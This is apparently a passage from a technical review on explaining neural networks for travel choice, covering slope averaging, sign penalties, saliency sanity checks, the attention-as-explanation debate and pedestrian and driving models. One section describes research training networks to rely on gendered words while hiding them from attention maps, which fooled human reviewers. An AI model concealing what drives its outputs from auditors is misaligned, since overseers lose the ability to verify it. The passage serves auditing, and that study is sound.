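When a ratio is averaged over several runs, the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose that in two runs an extra minute lowers the probability of driving by 0.0125, but an extra dollar lowers it by 0.05 in one run and 0.005 in the other. The two values of time are $15 and $150 an hour, which average $82.50. Averaging the slopes first gives 0.0125 / 0.0275 dollars a minute, or about $27 an hour, which is the ensemble's value of time. Wang, Wang and Zhao had this problem when they calculated the benefit of making driving a dollar cheaper, which requires dividing by each person's marginal utility of money. Individual runs gave unreasonable values for that utility, so they averaged it over the 100 runs before dividing. This gave a benefit of about $520, close to the logit model's $491.

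*Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (Villarraga and Daziano, 2025) treats the disagreement between retrained networks as information about uncertainty. In Bayesian statistics, a *posterior* gives each possible set of weights a probability based on the data and prior assumptions. A collection of retrained networks can approximate a posterior. The average of their predictions then accounts for uncertainty about which network is right, and the spread shows how large that uncertainty is. The approximation can be poor, because many runs may end up in the same region of weights or should be given unequal probabilities.

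Their own model adds two network terms to a simple utility formula. They first fit the formula alone, then switch on the networks and keep training with random noise in each step, which produces a series of plausible models instead of a single best one. They calculate the derivative of interest for every saved model, and the middle 95% of the results form a *credible interval*. The earlier *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025) plots such intervals for each individual's value of time.

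An interval conveys more of the uncertainty than a single elasticity, but it depends on which models the procedure explores. Villarraga and Daziano keep the search near the simple formula so that the model reverts to it when data are scarce. This makes the results more stable, but it can leave out very different networks that fit equally well. If every recorded car trip cost exactly 50 cents a minute, a good interval for the effect of cost separate from time should be extremely wide, and a narrow one would mostly reflect the prior assumptions.

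### Wrong signs in newer networks

Newer designs still have the problem. In *DeepLogit*, two of the route-choice networks predict that a longer ride makes a route more attractive for trips under 40 minutes, and four predict that a longer walk does so for walks under 15 minutes.

*Alternative Graph Neural Networks* reports how often the value of time makes sense in London data. The researchers counted a value as valid only if both longer travel time and higher cost lowered the option's utility. For car trips:

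| Model | Valid values of time | Median, pounds per hour | Mean, pounds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 100% | 39.68 | 39.68 |
| TasteNet-MNL | 100% | 47.21 | 58.59 |
| Separate network for each mode | 13.8% | 28.56 | 97.88 |
| Attention between modes | 34.3% | 121.05 | 1,065.39 |

The attention model had the best test log-likelihood of the nine model families, but its value of time was valid for only about a third of car observations. For transit, the flexible networks gave valid values for between 79% and 87% of observations.

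These figures use utility slopes, which a shift common to all options can distort. This distortion could affect the attention model, where each mode's utility can depend on the other modes' costs. It cannot explain the 13.8% for separate networks, where each mode's utility depends only on that mode's cost and time and on the traveller. A more likely reason is that the data contain little information about the effect of car costs. Half of the trips would have cost 57 pence or less by car, so small errors in the cost slope can easily reverse its sign.

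The paper also sorts travellers into three groups by their attention weights. In the youngest group, transit was the most common choice, and the weights favoured information from the car option. The researchers rightly describe these weights as the flow of information inside the model, not as a measure of which modes people would switch between.

Stability was tested on a related model that learns one fixed set of links between the travel modes for everyone. Across 20 training runs, the sets of links from two runs overlapped by 0.656 on average, where 1 means identical. Random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.606 on average, so the agreement was only slightly better than chance. The test did not cover the attention weights, and it would be useful to know whether the three groups of travellers reappear after retraining.

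### Penalising slopes of the wrong sign

Instead of averaging away irregular slopes, researchers can discourage them during training. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in a later paper also titled *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, start by measuring how often a model obeys the law of demand, which says that people buy less of something as it becomes more expensive. For each person they raise the cost of an option slightly and check the change in its probability:

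regularity = share of people for whom (change in P) / (change in cost) < ε

In the strong version, ε is just below zero, so the probability must fall, while in the weak version ε is just above zero, so the probability can also stay the same.

They then add a second penalty to the usual training penalty:

total penalty = prediction penalty + λ × sum of the wrong-sign slopes

A person whose probability of driving rises by 0.02 per dollar of driving cost adds 0.02 × λ to the penalty, while someone whose probability falls adds nothing. A larger λ makes the rule stricter, but the model can still break it where doing so improves prediction enough. Feng and colleagues penalise only the effects of an option's cost and time on the probability of choosing that option, not the effects on other options.

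The tests used travel surveys from Chicago and London, and each network was trained ten times. The large samples had 10,000 trips and the small ones about 1,500, including test trips. In a third test, the networks trained on cheaper trips and then predicted choices for the most expensive fifth, ranked by driving cost in Chicago and by transit fare in London. The table gives strong regularity and the log-likelihood of the test choices, where values closer to zero are better. All results are for the version of the method that penalises probability slopes.

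| Test | Regularity without penalty | Regularity with penalty | Log-likelihood without penalty | Log-likelihood with penalty | Logit log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, large | 88.8% | 99.0% | −1,351.9 | −1,344.3 | −1,426.3 |
| London, large | 95.0% | 99.4% | −1,292.0 | −1,288.6 | −1,366.9 |
| Chicago, small | 66.4% | 98.5% | −375.1 | −367.9 | −380.2 |
| London, small | 90.4% | 99.9% | −322.6 | −328.8 | −331.2 |
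| Chicago, expensive trips | 31.7% | 85.7% | −1,356.1 | −1,243.5 | −2,025.7 |
| London, expensive trips | 18.5% | 96.8% | −1,137.9 | −1,110.4 | −1,301.6 |

Feng and colleagues report gains in regularity of about 6 percentage points in large samples, 20 in small ones and 65 for expensive trips. The last result matters most for policy, because a new toll often creates prices that nobody in the records has paid. Without the penalty, fewer than a third of the slopes for expensive trips had the right sign. The logit model had the right sign almost everywhere but predicted these choices worse than either network.

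Penalising the size of slopes instead of their sign, a common technique in computer science, did not help. In the large Chicago sample it reduced strong regularity from 88.8% to between 71% and 86%, depending on the version, because it flattens correct slopes as well as wrong ones. A model can satisfy weak regularity even if its predictions do not respond to cost. One version of TasteNet, which replaced any positive cost coefficient with zero, scored 100% on weak regularity in that sample but 42.6% on strong regularity.

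### Assuming the law of demand

If training penalises a network whenever higher costs attract people, a downward-sloping demand curve shows that the penalty worked and is not a discovery about travellers. With two options, the effect of one option's cost on demand for the other isn't a discovery either, because the other option must gain whatever the first one loses. With three or more, the data still determine which of the others gains.

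Feng and colleagues point out that logit modellers do something similar. When a cost coefficient comes out positive, the analyst changes the formula or looks for problems in the data, and eventually reports a model with the expected sign. Published logit models therefore give plausible results partly because analysts select the ones that do.

This reply shows that networks deserve no special criticism for using the assumption, but the sign is still not evidence in either case. In practice, a wrong sign in a logit model is a visible warning, perhaps that expensive trips differ from cheap ones in some unrecorded way, whereas a penalty can hide that warning. Researchers could avoid this by also reporting the unpenalised network's regularity, as Feng and colleagues do.

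The held-out predictions provide more independent support, because the penalty rewards correct signs rather than correct predictions. A better log-likelihood on new trips therefore suggests that the assumption helped the network learn something true. The log-likelihood improved in five of the six tests. It became worse in the small London sample, although a version that penalised utility slopes improved it to −317.8. The gains in the large samples were slight, and raising λ too far made predictions worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that a conflict between the penalty and the data may reveal real exceptions, since some people may respond irregularly to certain prices.

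### Building the sign into the network

A *monotonic* network rules out the wrong signs that a penalty only makes rare. One method feeds in cost with a minus sign and forces every weight on the routes from cost to the option's utility to be zero or positive, so a higher cost can never raise that utility. A higher cost must also not lower the other options' utilities, or it could still raise this option's probability. The easiest way to ensure this is to leave the cost out of those utilities.

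*Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (2026) trains a network on more than a billion rows of retail transactions, with the constraint that predicted demand falls as price rises. Its prediction errors were lower than those of a decision-tree method and double machine learning, a technique for estimating causal effects. This supports using the network to forecast, but the true elasticities are unknown, so the lower errors do not show that it estimates elasticities more accurately.

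Other designs keep a formula for the part that planners need to read. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* describes L-MNL, in which an analyst writes the utility formula for some variables and a network models the rest. Wang, Sun and colleagues use a similar division to repair large pretrained models such as Mitra. They first fit a choice model with constrained coefficients, then freeze it and train a correction that uses the large model's predictions. The combined model was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than a logit model and always responded correctly to price.

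*A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) plots the contribution of cost to utility with the distribution of observed costs above it, so a reader can see how much data supports each part of the curve. Such a display would be useful for monotonic networks too, because a curve can slope the right way throughout and still have the wrong steepness where data are scarce. In the London results, logit and TasteNet-MNL both had valid signs for every car trip, but their median values of time differed by about £7.50 an hour.

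## Controlled tests of gradients and attention

Nobody knows the true value of time of London's travellers, so those results cannot show which of the two models comes closer to it. In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer in advance. They might erase what a network has learned, which should change a good explanation, or generate data in which only a few chosen inputs matter. Almost all such tests have used networks that classify images or texts. Behavioural models compute gradients and attention weights in the same way, so a flaw in the method affects them too. The flaw may do more or less harm in these models, because a travel survey has a few dozen inputs with separate meanings, while a photograph has thousands of pixels that largely repeat their neighbours.

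### Scrambling what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

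Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular method for producing sharp pictures, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. It alters the chain rule by setting negative derivatives to zero as it passes them back through each hidden unit. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the two paths from the car's cost to its utility contributed −0.3 and +0.1, which add up to a gradient of −0.2. Guided backpropagation discards the −0.3 and returns +0.1, so a planner would conclude that a higher cost makes driving more attractive.

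Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input are easy to misjudge by eye. A bird in a photograph was still recognisable in them after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several layers. The sizes of the scores remained correlated with the original ones, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The resemblance comes from multiplying by the input. A black pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient, so the outline of a white digit on a black background survives in any such map.

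Travel data can mislead in the same way. Gradient times input gives a $40 car trip a score 20 times as large as a $2 train fare if the two slopes are equally steep. In an untrained network the slopes are random, but the expensive trip will still usually have the larger score, so a bar chart that ignores signs could look sensible before the network has learned anything about travellers.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and again found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambling. But passing shows little, since a method that reversed the sign of every gradient would pass as easily as the gradient itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling test to a transformer for images, found little similarity between the maps from before and after scrambling, and inferred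 that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

The procedure also applies to data other than images. A choice modeller could shuffle the recorded choices among travellers, retrain the model and compare the two sets of explanations. If cost, time and income keep the same ranking, that ranking cannot reflect how people's choices depended on them, because shuffling removes that dependence.

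Small changes to an image can also greatly alter its map without changing the predicted class, according to work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that Adebayo and colleagues cite. This can happen because slopes jump when a hidden unit switches on or off. If a unit in a travel network switches on when the car's cost passes $10, the slope of the car's utility might go from −0.1 to −0.3 per dollar. Trips that cost $9.99 and $10.01 would then have nearly the same predicted probability but very different slopes. Computing the slope at several nearby prices would reveal the jump.

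### Removing inputs and training again

Another test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the network predicts. As with Shapley values, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a 20-mile drive that takes no time. Accuracy could then drop sharply because the input is strange rather than because driving time is important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their classifier recognised 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so the original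 network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

The *remove and retrain* test removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important from both the training and test images, then trains new networks on the altered images, five for each version of the data. If the explanation has found the important pixels, the new networks should perform badly. On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random, and usually less. SmoothGrad did not help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, reduced accuracy far more than random removal.

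Later work gives reasons to doubt this ranking of methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that, on small photographs, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients were gone. The paper's own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that processing a map without reference to the network or the data can often improve its score, even though this cannot add information about what the network computes. They trace the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps. The likely reason is that a blurry map removes whole patches, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can work out what is missing.

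A test that retrains the network also shows more about which features matter in a dataset than about one trained model, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out. Suppose again that every recorded car trip costs exactly 50 cents a minute and that the planner's network has learned the formula 1 − 0.3 × cost. If an analyst removes cost and retrains, the new network predicts equally well from driving time. The test would rate cost as unimportant, although the planner's forecast for a toll depends only on cost.

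An analyst who wants to explain the planner's network should therefore alter its inputs, using replacement values that could really occur, such as the cost of a similar trip. Retraining is suited to finding out whether the records contain information about cost that is not also in the other inputs. Researchers face the same choice when they delete a lane marking from a camera image or a neighbour from a crowd, as in the tests on driving and walking models in the next section.

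### Signals planted in artificial data

Hooker and colleagues tested their procedure on synthetic data. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about a yes-or-no label. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed inputs according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone and then collapsed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

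The way the data were generated allows another explanation for the quick fall. All 16 numbers also contained a shared disturbance, roughly ten times as strong as the signal. A model can use the 12 uninformative numbers to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Removing those 12 numbers would then worsen the model's performance because it depended on them, even though they contain no information about the label by themselves.

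The same thing can happen in a survey. Suppose people decide whether to take the train based on how many minutes, t, they have to wait for it. The survey asks about this wait and about the walk through the station, which takes everyone 2 minutes. People in a hurry overstate both by the same amount, e, so their answers are t + e and 2 + e. Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels e and leaves t − 2. A network that predicts well will therefore learn equal and opposite slopes for the two answers.

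The large slope for the walk is faithful to the network, since changing that answer would change the prediction. But a planner would be wrong to conclude that the length of the walk influences people, because the walk is the same length for everyone. When a gradient map does not match a planted signal, researchers should therefore check whether the method misdescribes the model or the model uses an input they considered irrelevant. This is easy to check in a linear model because its slopes are its coefficients.

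### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known tests of attention date from 2019 and used text classifiers. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then averaged the results with a single attention layer. When the attention layer assigns a weight to a word, the numbers representing that word already contain information from the words around it.

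Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They compared the weights with gradients using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs. For messages about hockey or baseball, the correlation was only 0.08 or 0.13, depending on the predicted topic. A simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging the results had correlations of about 0.65 on both datasets.

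Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients for this comparison, so the gradients measured only the value path described earlier. That could have artificially lowered the agreement. However, they also deleted words one at a time, which lets the weights adjust, and found similarly low correlations.

The researchers then changed the attention weights directly. In one negative film review, the network put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes. In these records, a few words probably determined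 the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

These alternative weights are unsurprising, since the earlier proof showed that different weights can produce the same weighted average. A review has 179 words on average, each with its own weight, but the prediction is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network would never produce the alternative weights itself. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas the network computes its weights with a trained component that has to work for every text.

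Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. They made all the attention weights equal and measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For the hockey and baseball messages, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. For diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that the hockey and baseball dataset can't help decide whether attention explains anything. This excludes the dataset with the lowest correlations from the evidence against attention.

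They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews, but for records without diabetes they varied so much that the alternatives Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found unstable attention weights, especially for diabetes. This instability weakens Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention, but it is also a problem in itself, because a planner could hardly base a policy on weights that change with the starting point.

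For a fairer version of the experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second network to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible:

penalty = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. The second network could have considerably different attention weights from the original and still classify equally well. On long film reviews, for example, its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its weights were still less extreme than those found for each text separately. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one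 sentence follows from another, so the result may be limited to simple classification.

Finally, they tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
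|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than equal ones in every case and, except for anaemia, much better than the deliberately different ones. Ordinary training had clearly taught the network which words are informative. But this evidence is about the words and comes from a different network, so it doesn't show whether the original network relied on a particular word when it classified a particular text.

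Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of what was responsible for the output, and they took equally good alternative weights as evidence against any one set. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, and that a plausible account is enough for some purposes. They also accepted that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not the ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Someone who uses a behavioural model to learn how people decide needs a faithful account, because a plausible map may only repeat what the analyst already believed.

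### Removing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. This test avoids comparing attention with a second, equally uncertain measure.

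One test used a network that weighted the sentences of questions posted on Yahoo, and compared the effect of removing the sentence with the most weight to that of removing a random one. For 8.7% of questions, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the network's choice of category but removing the random one did not. The reverse was true for 1.3%, so the weights carry some information about importance. But for 89.6% of questions neither removal changed the category, perhaps because several sentences indicated the topic.

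They then removed items in ranked order until the category changed, which should take fewer removals if the ranking is good. One ranking used the attention weights. Another used the derivative of the winning category's probability with respect to each weight, and so ignored how large the weights were. In all 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the derivative ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of weight and derivative often worked slightly better still. This fits the example of the pedestrian and the runner, where the contribution to the output was the weight times the value.

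Attention did much better in networks without any mixing, where its ranking was about as good as the derivative ranking or better. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports the same diagnosis. It changed recurrent networks to keep the representations of different words distinct. Removing the words with high weights then changed decisions sooner, and shuffling the weights affected the output more.

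In behavioural models, the meaning of an attention weight depends on whether earlier layers mix information between inputs. The zebrafish network does not do this, but a network that first runs a recurrent layer over someone's travel diary does, which makes it closer to the text classifiers. In that network, a large weight on Tuesday's trip to work may reflect information from Monday.

### Networks trained to hide what they use

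Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built networks that depended on certain words but gave them almost no attention. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers had thinned out the female surgeons and male physicians in the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr" helped with the prediction. They then added a second penalty to the training:

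penalty for attention = −λ × ln(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. In a recurrent network, it reduced the attention on gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network trained on biographies without those words reached only 93.3%, so the network trained with the penalty was almost certainly still using them.

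Pruthi and colleagues examined how networks could use words with small attention weights, in a task where the network had to identify a person's gender from pronouns. When they set the weights on the pronouns to zero, the recurrent network still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because it had already copied the information to neighbouring words. The accuracy of a network that could not pass information between words fell to about 50%. That network had compensated for the small weights by making the values of the pronouns larger.

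People also found the manipulated maps convincing. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with the attention weights highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. The sample was small, but the three students agreed almost perfectly.

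Hiding sometimes reduced accuracy. In a test of film sentiment where the networks had to ignore the review itself, the smaller networks lost accuracy and only the transformer BERT kept it. The experiment also provides little evidence about networks that nobody has tried to manipulate. In practice, it gives auditors a reason not to accept an attention map as proof. If a company offers one to show that its model of travellers ignores income, the auditor should change the recorded income and check whether the predictions change.

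### Switching off attention heads

Researchers who study transformers have moved from inspecting the weights of attention heads to intervening on the heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a researcher sets the output of one head to zero, measures how much worse the network performs, and repeats this for every head. When Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 with the 144 heads of BERT, zeroing most heads individually made little difference to performance.

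Switching off a single attention head can make it seem unimportant when it isn't. Suppose two heads in a driving model both signal that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, and the later layers need only one of the signals. Switching off either head alone would change nothing, but switching off both could severely impair the model. Kadem and Zheng note that later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing head.

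A head may rarely output zero, so setting its output to zero can give the rest of the network inputs unlike those it received in training. Many researchers therefore replace the head's output with its average over a dataset. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the head may not produce that average for any actual input. Kadem and Zheng also point to recent work that suppresses toxic text by intervening on selected heads. These interventions show that the heads affect the network's output, which no attention map can show alone.

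### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

The newest test checks whether an explanation predicts what a network will do in situations that differ from its training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the researchers excluded all such strings from training. Similarly, the three formulas for car utility give the same results for every recorded trip but different results for the toll.

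All the networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly, but they differed widely on unfamiliar ones. Some followed the counting rule, others came close to the nesting rule, and a few of the shallowest classified strings by their first bracket. Li and colleagues then tried to predict these differences from attention weights on familiar strings alone. They looked for heads whose weights separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions.

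Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head. The 96% figure is weaker evidence for two-layer networks, because only 2% of all two-layer networks leaned towards counting, but the association also held among three-layer networks. In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. Of the models with a comparable attention pattern, 76% used the grammatical structure of the sentence, and 85% of the models that used grammatical structure had the pattern.

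The researchers then made all the attention weights in the bracket networks equal, which erased the patterns. If a network had heads that always attended to the misplaced brackets, it now followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But if it had heads that switched between misplaced and other brackets depending on how the string ended, it followed the rule *more* often. These heads were a reliable sign that a network had learned the nesting rule, even though their attention patterns made it follow the rule less often. In the question experiment, erasing the pattern changed almost nothing. An attention pattern can therefore help predict a network's behaviour even when it is not the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

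The effects of interventions on familiar data also poorly predicted their effects on unfamiliar data. Equal attention weights reduced accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A head in a travel model could therefore affect predictions for trips with a new toll even if switching it off leaves predictions for recorded trips unchanged.

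These results come from small networks and artificial tasks, and Li and colleagues needed hundreds of trained networks to establish which patterns were informative. To study a toll, a planner can more simply enter the new cost and run the network. Attention patterns would be more valuable where nobody can list the unfamiliar situations in advance, such as the street scenes a driving model might have to process.

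## Tests on models of drivers, pedestrians and viewers

Researchers working on driving models were among the first to check an attention map by altering the input. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained networks to steer from about 16 hours of human driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. They used the attention map to find image regions that might matter, then hid each region to see whether it did.

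### Masking what a steering network attends to

The network starts with image-processing layers like those of the NVIDIA steering network. They turn each camera image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, with 64 numbers describing each one. A recurrent layer helps to score the locations, and softmax turns the 200 scores into attention weights. The network then multiplies the numbers at each location by that location's weight:

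y(i) = α(i) × x(i) for each location i

Most attention layers would add up the results, but Kim and Canny kept all 200 lists separate because this made the predictions more accurate. The theorem about different weights giving the same average therefore does not apply. But later layers can still discard the information from a location with a large weight, so the map alone does not show what affects the steering.

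The map also depends on a training penalty that favors spreading attention over more of the image. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error was 2.52 degrees without the penalty and 2.44 degrees with the strongest version, which produced wider maps. Two networks can therefore steer about equally well but produce different maps. Similar networks without attention had errors of 2.54 and 2.58 degrees, so adding attention did not make steering less accurate.

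To test a map, Kim and Canny grouped highlighted points that were close together in space and time into "blobs". They blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image and measured how much worse the network predicted the driver's steering. If hiding a blob made no real difference, they removed it from the map. They removed 62% of the blobs in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre, so most of the highlighted regions were not reasons for the predicted steering.

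Kim and Canny suggest that this happens because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes in a place where road signs often stand, and later layers detect that there is no sign. Hiding the bushes then doesn't change the steering, although a sign in the same place might have changed it.

The percentages are rough. Some blobs may have seemed to matter only because a black patch is an unfamiliar input, which would make 62% too low. But if the network can follow the lane using either of two lane markings, hiding one at a time might change nothing, which would make 62% too high. The test could also miss a region that changes the steering without increasing the error.

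In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) of the self-driving company Waymo also found that attention maps highlighted too much. When they added an ordinary attention layer to a driving network, the maps were vague and the predictions became less accurate. They then compressed the attended information into one short list of numbers, which limited how much of the input the network could use. The maps became sparser, often picking out particular vehicles, and accuracy improved slightly. However, the short list could not hold enough detail about the road, so they sent the road layout to the rest of the network separately. A stretch of road that is dark on the map may therefore still affect the network's predictions. Kim and Bansal raise a similar objection to an earlier design in which the *whole* input bypassed the attention layer.

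### Do pedestrian models use other pedestrians?

Pedestrian models usually receive a list of people and their positions, so researchers can delete one person and still have a scene that could have happened. Removing an object from a camera image is hard to do without leaving a strange patch. Makansi and colleagues deleted people from the inputs of three pedestrian models, Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet. Each model has a module that combines information about neighbours, and the model's creators had credited that module with part of the model's accuracy.

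They calculated Shapley values, but divided up the model's prediction error instead of the prediction itself. A neighbour's value is therefore the amount by which including that neighbour improves the forecast. The baseline for a neighbour is the same scene without them, and the baseline for the person's own past path is standing still. The *social interaction score* summarises the results for a dataset:

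score = average over scenes of the largest contribution by any one neighbour

This measure is generous because a scene counts if even one neighbour is useful. For comparison, the researchers added people from other times or places, who could not have influenced the path.

The tests used three common datasets: ETH-UCY, which contains pedestrian recordings; the Stanford Drone Dataset, with over 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists and other road users; and nuScenes, with traffic in Boston and Singapore. On all three, the score was close to zero, and real neighbours contributed about as much as the randomly added ones. The models relied on the person's own past path. But on SportVU, a dataset of professional basketball games, other players clearly improved the forecasts and random players did not.

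Removing all the neighbours at once led to the same conclusion. The errors below are average distances between the actual path and the closest of several predicted paths. Units differ between rows, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable.

| Model | Data | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH-UCY | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
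| Trajectron++ | Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |

Social-STGCNN is a partial exception. Without neighbours, it gave the actual paths a somewhat lower likelihood, although its distance error stayed the same.

Information about neighbours barely improved Trajectron++'s predictions on street data but improved them a lot on basketball data. So having a module for an input doesn't show that a trained model uses that input. Attention weights don't show it either, because the model always assigns them to some neighbour, even if neighbours barely affect its predictions. Vemula and colleagues used the attention weights of a model trained on ETH-UCY to draw conclusions about whom people attend to in crowds. Makansi and colleagues did not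 test that model, but their results suggest checking whether deleting the neighbours changes its predictions before interpreting the weights.

Some later papers still do not test how a model's prediction changes when a road user is removed from the input. In an example from *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024), a model predicts that a car will wait for pedestrians to cross. The slower pedestrian has the highest attention score, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the prediction took that pedestrian into account. Deleting the pedestrian and running the model again would test this directly. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) instead compares versions of its model with and without components such as the one that labels interactions with neighbours as "in sync" or "conflict".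 This shows whether a component helps to produce a better model, but not whether the finished model responds to a particular neighbour.

Other researchers add a person instead of deleting one. *SocialCircle+* (2024), which calls this the "manual neighbor" approach, places an invented pedestrian with a simulated past path in a real scene and compares the predictions before and after. In a scene from *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024), a pedestrian's predicted path bends after the researchers add someone walking towards that pedestrian. These tests show that a model can respond to neighbours, but they don't show that it responds as a real pedestrian would.

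People on the street may respond to each other despite the near-zero scores. Makansi and colleagues point out that a model may fail to learn an influence that exists. The recordings may also contain few close encounters, or people may have begun to step aside so early that their own past paths already show it. A high score doesn't prove influence, though. If two basketball players both react to a shout from the bench, one player's movement may help predict the other's without affecting it.

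### Predictions that change without improving

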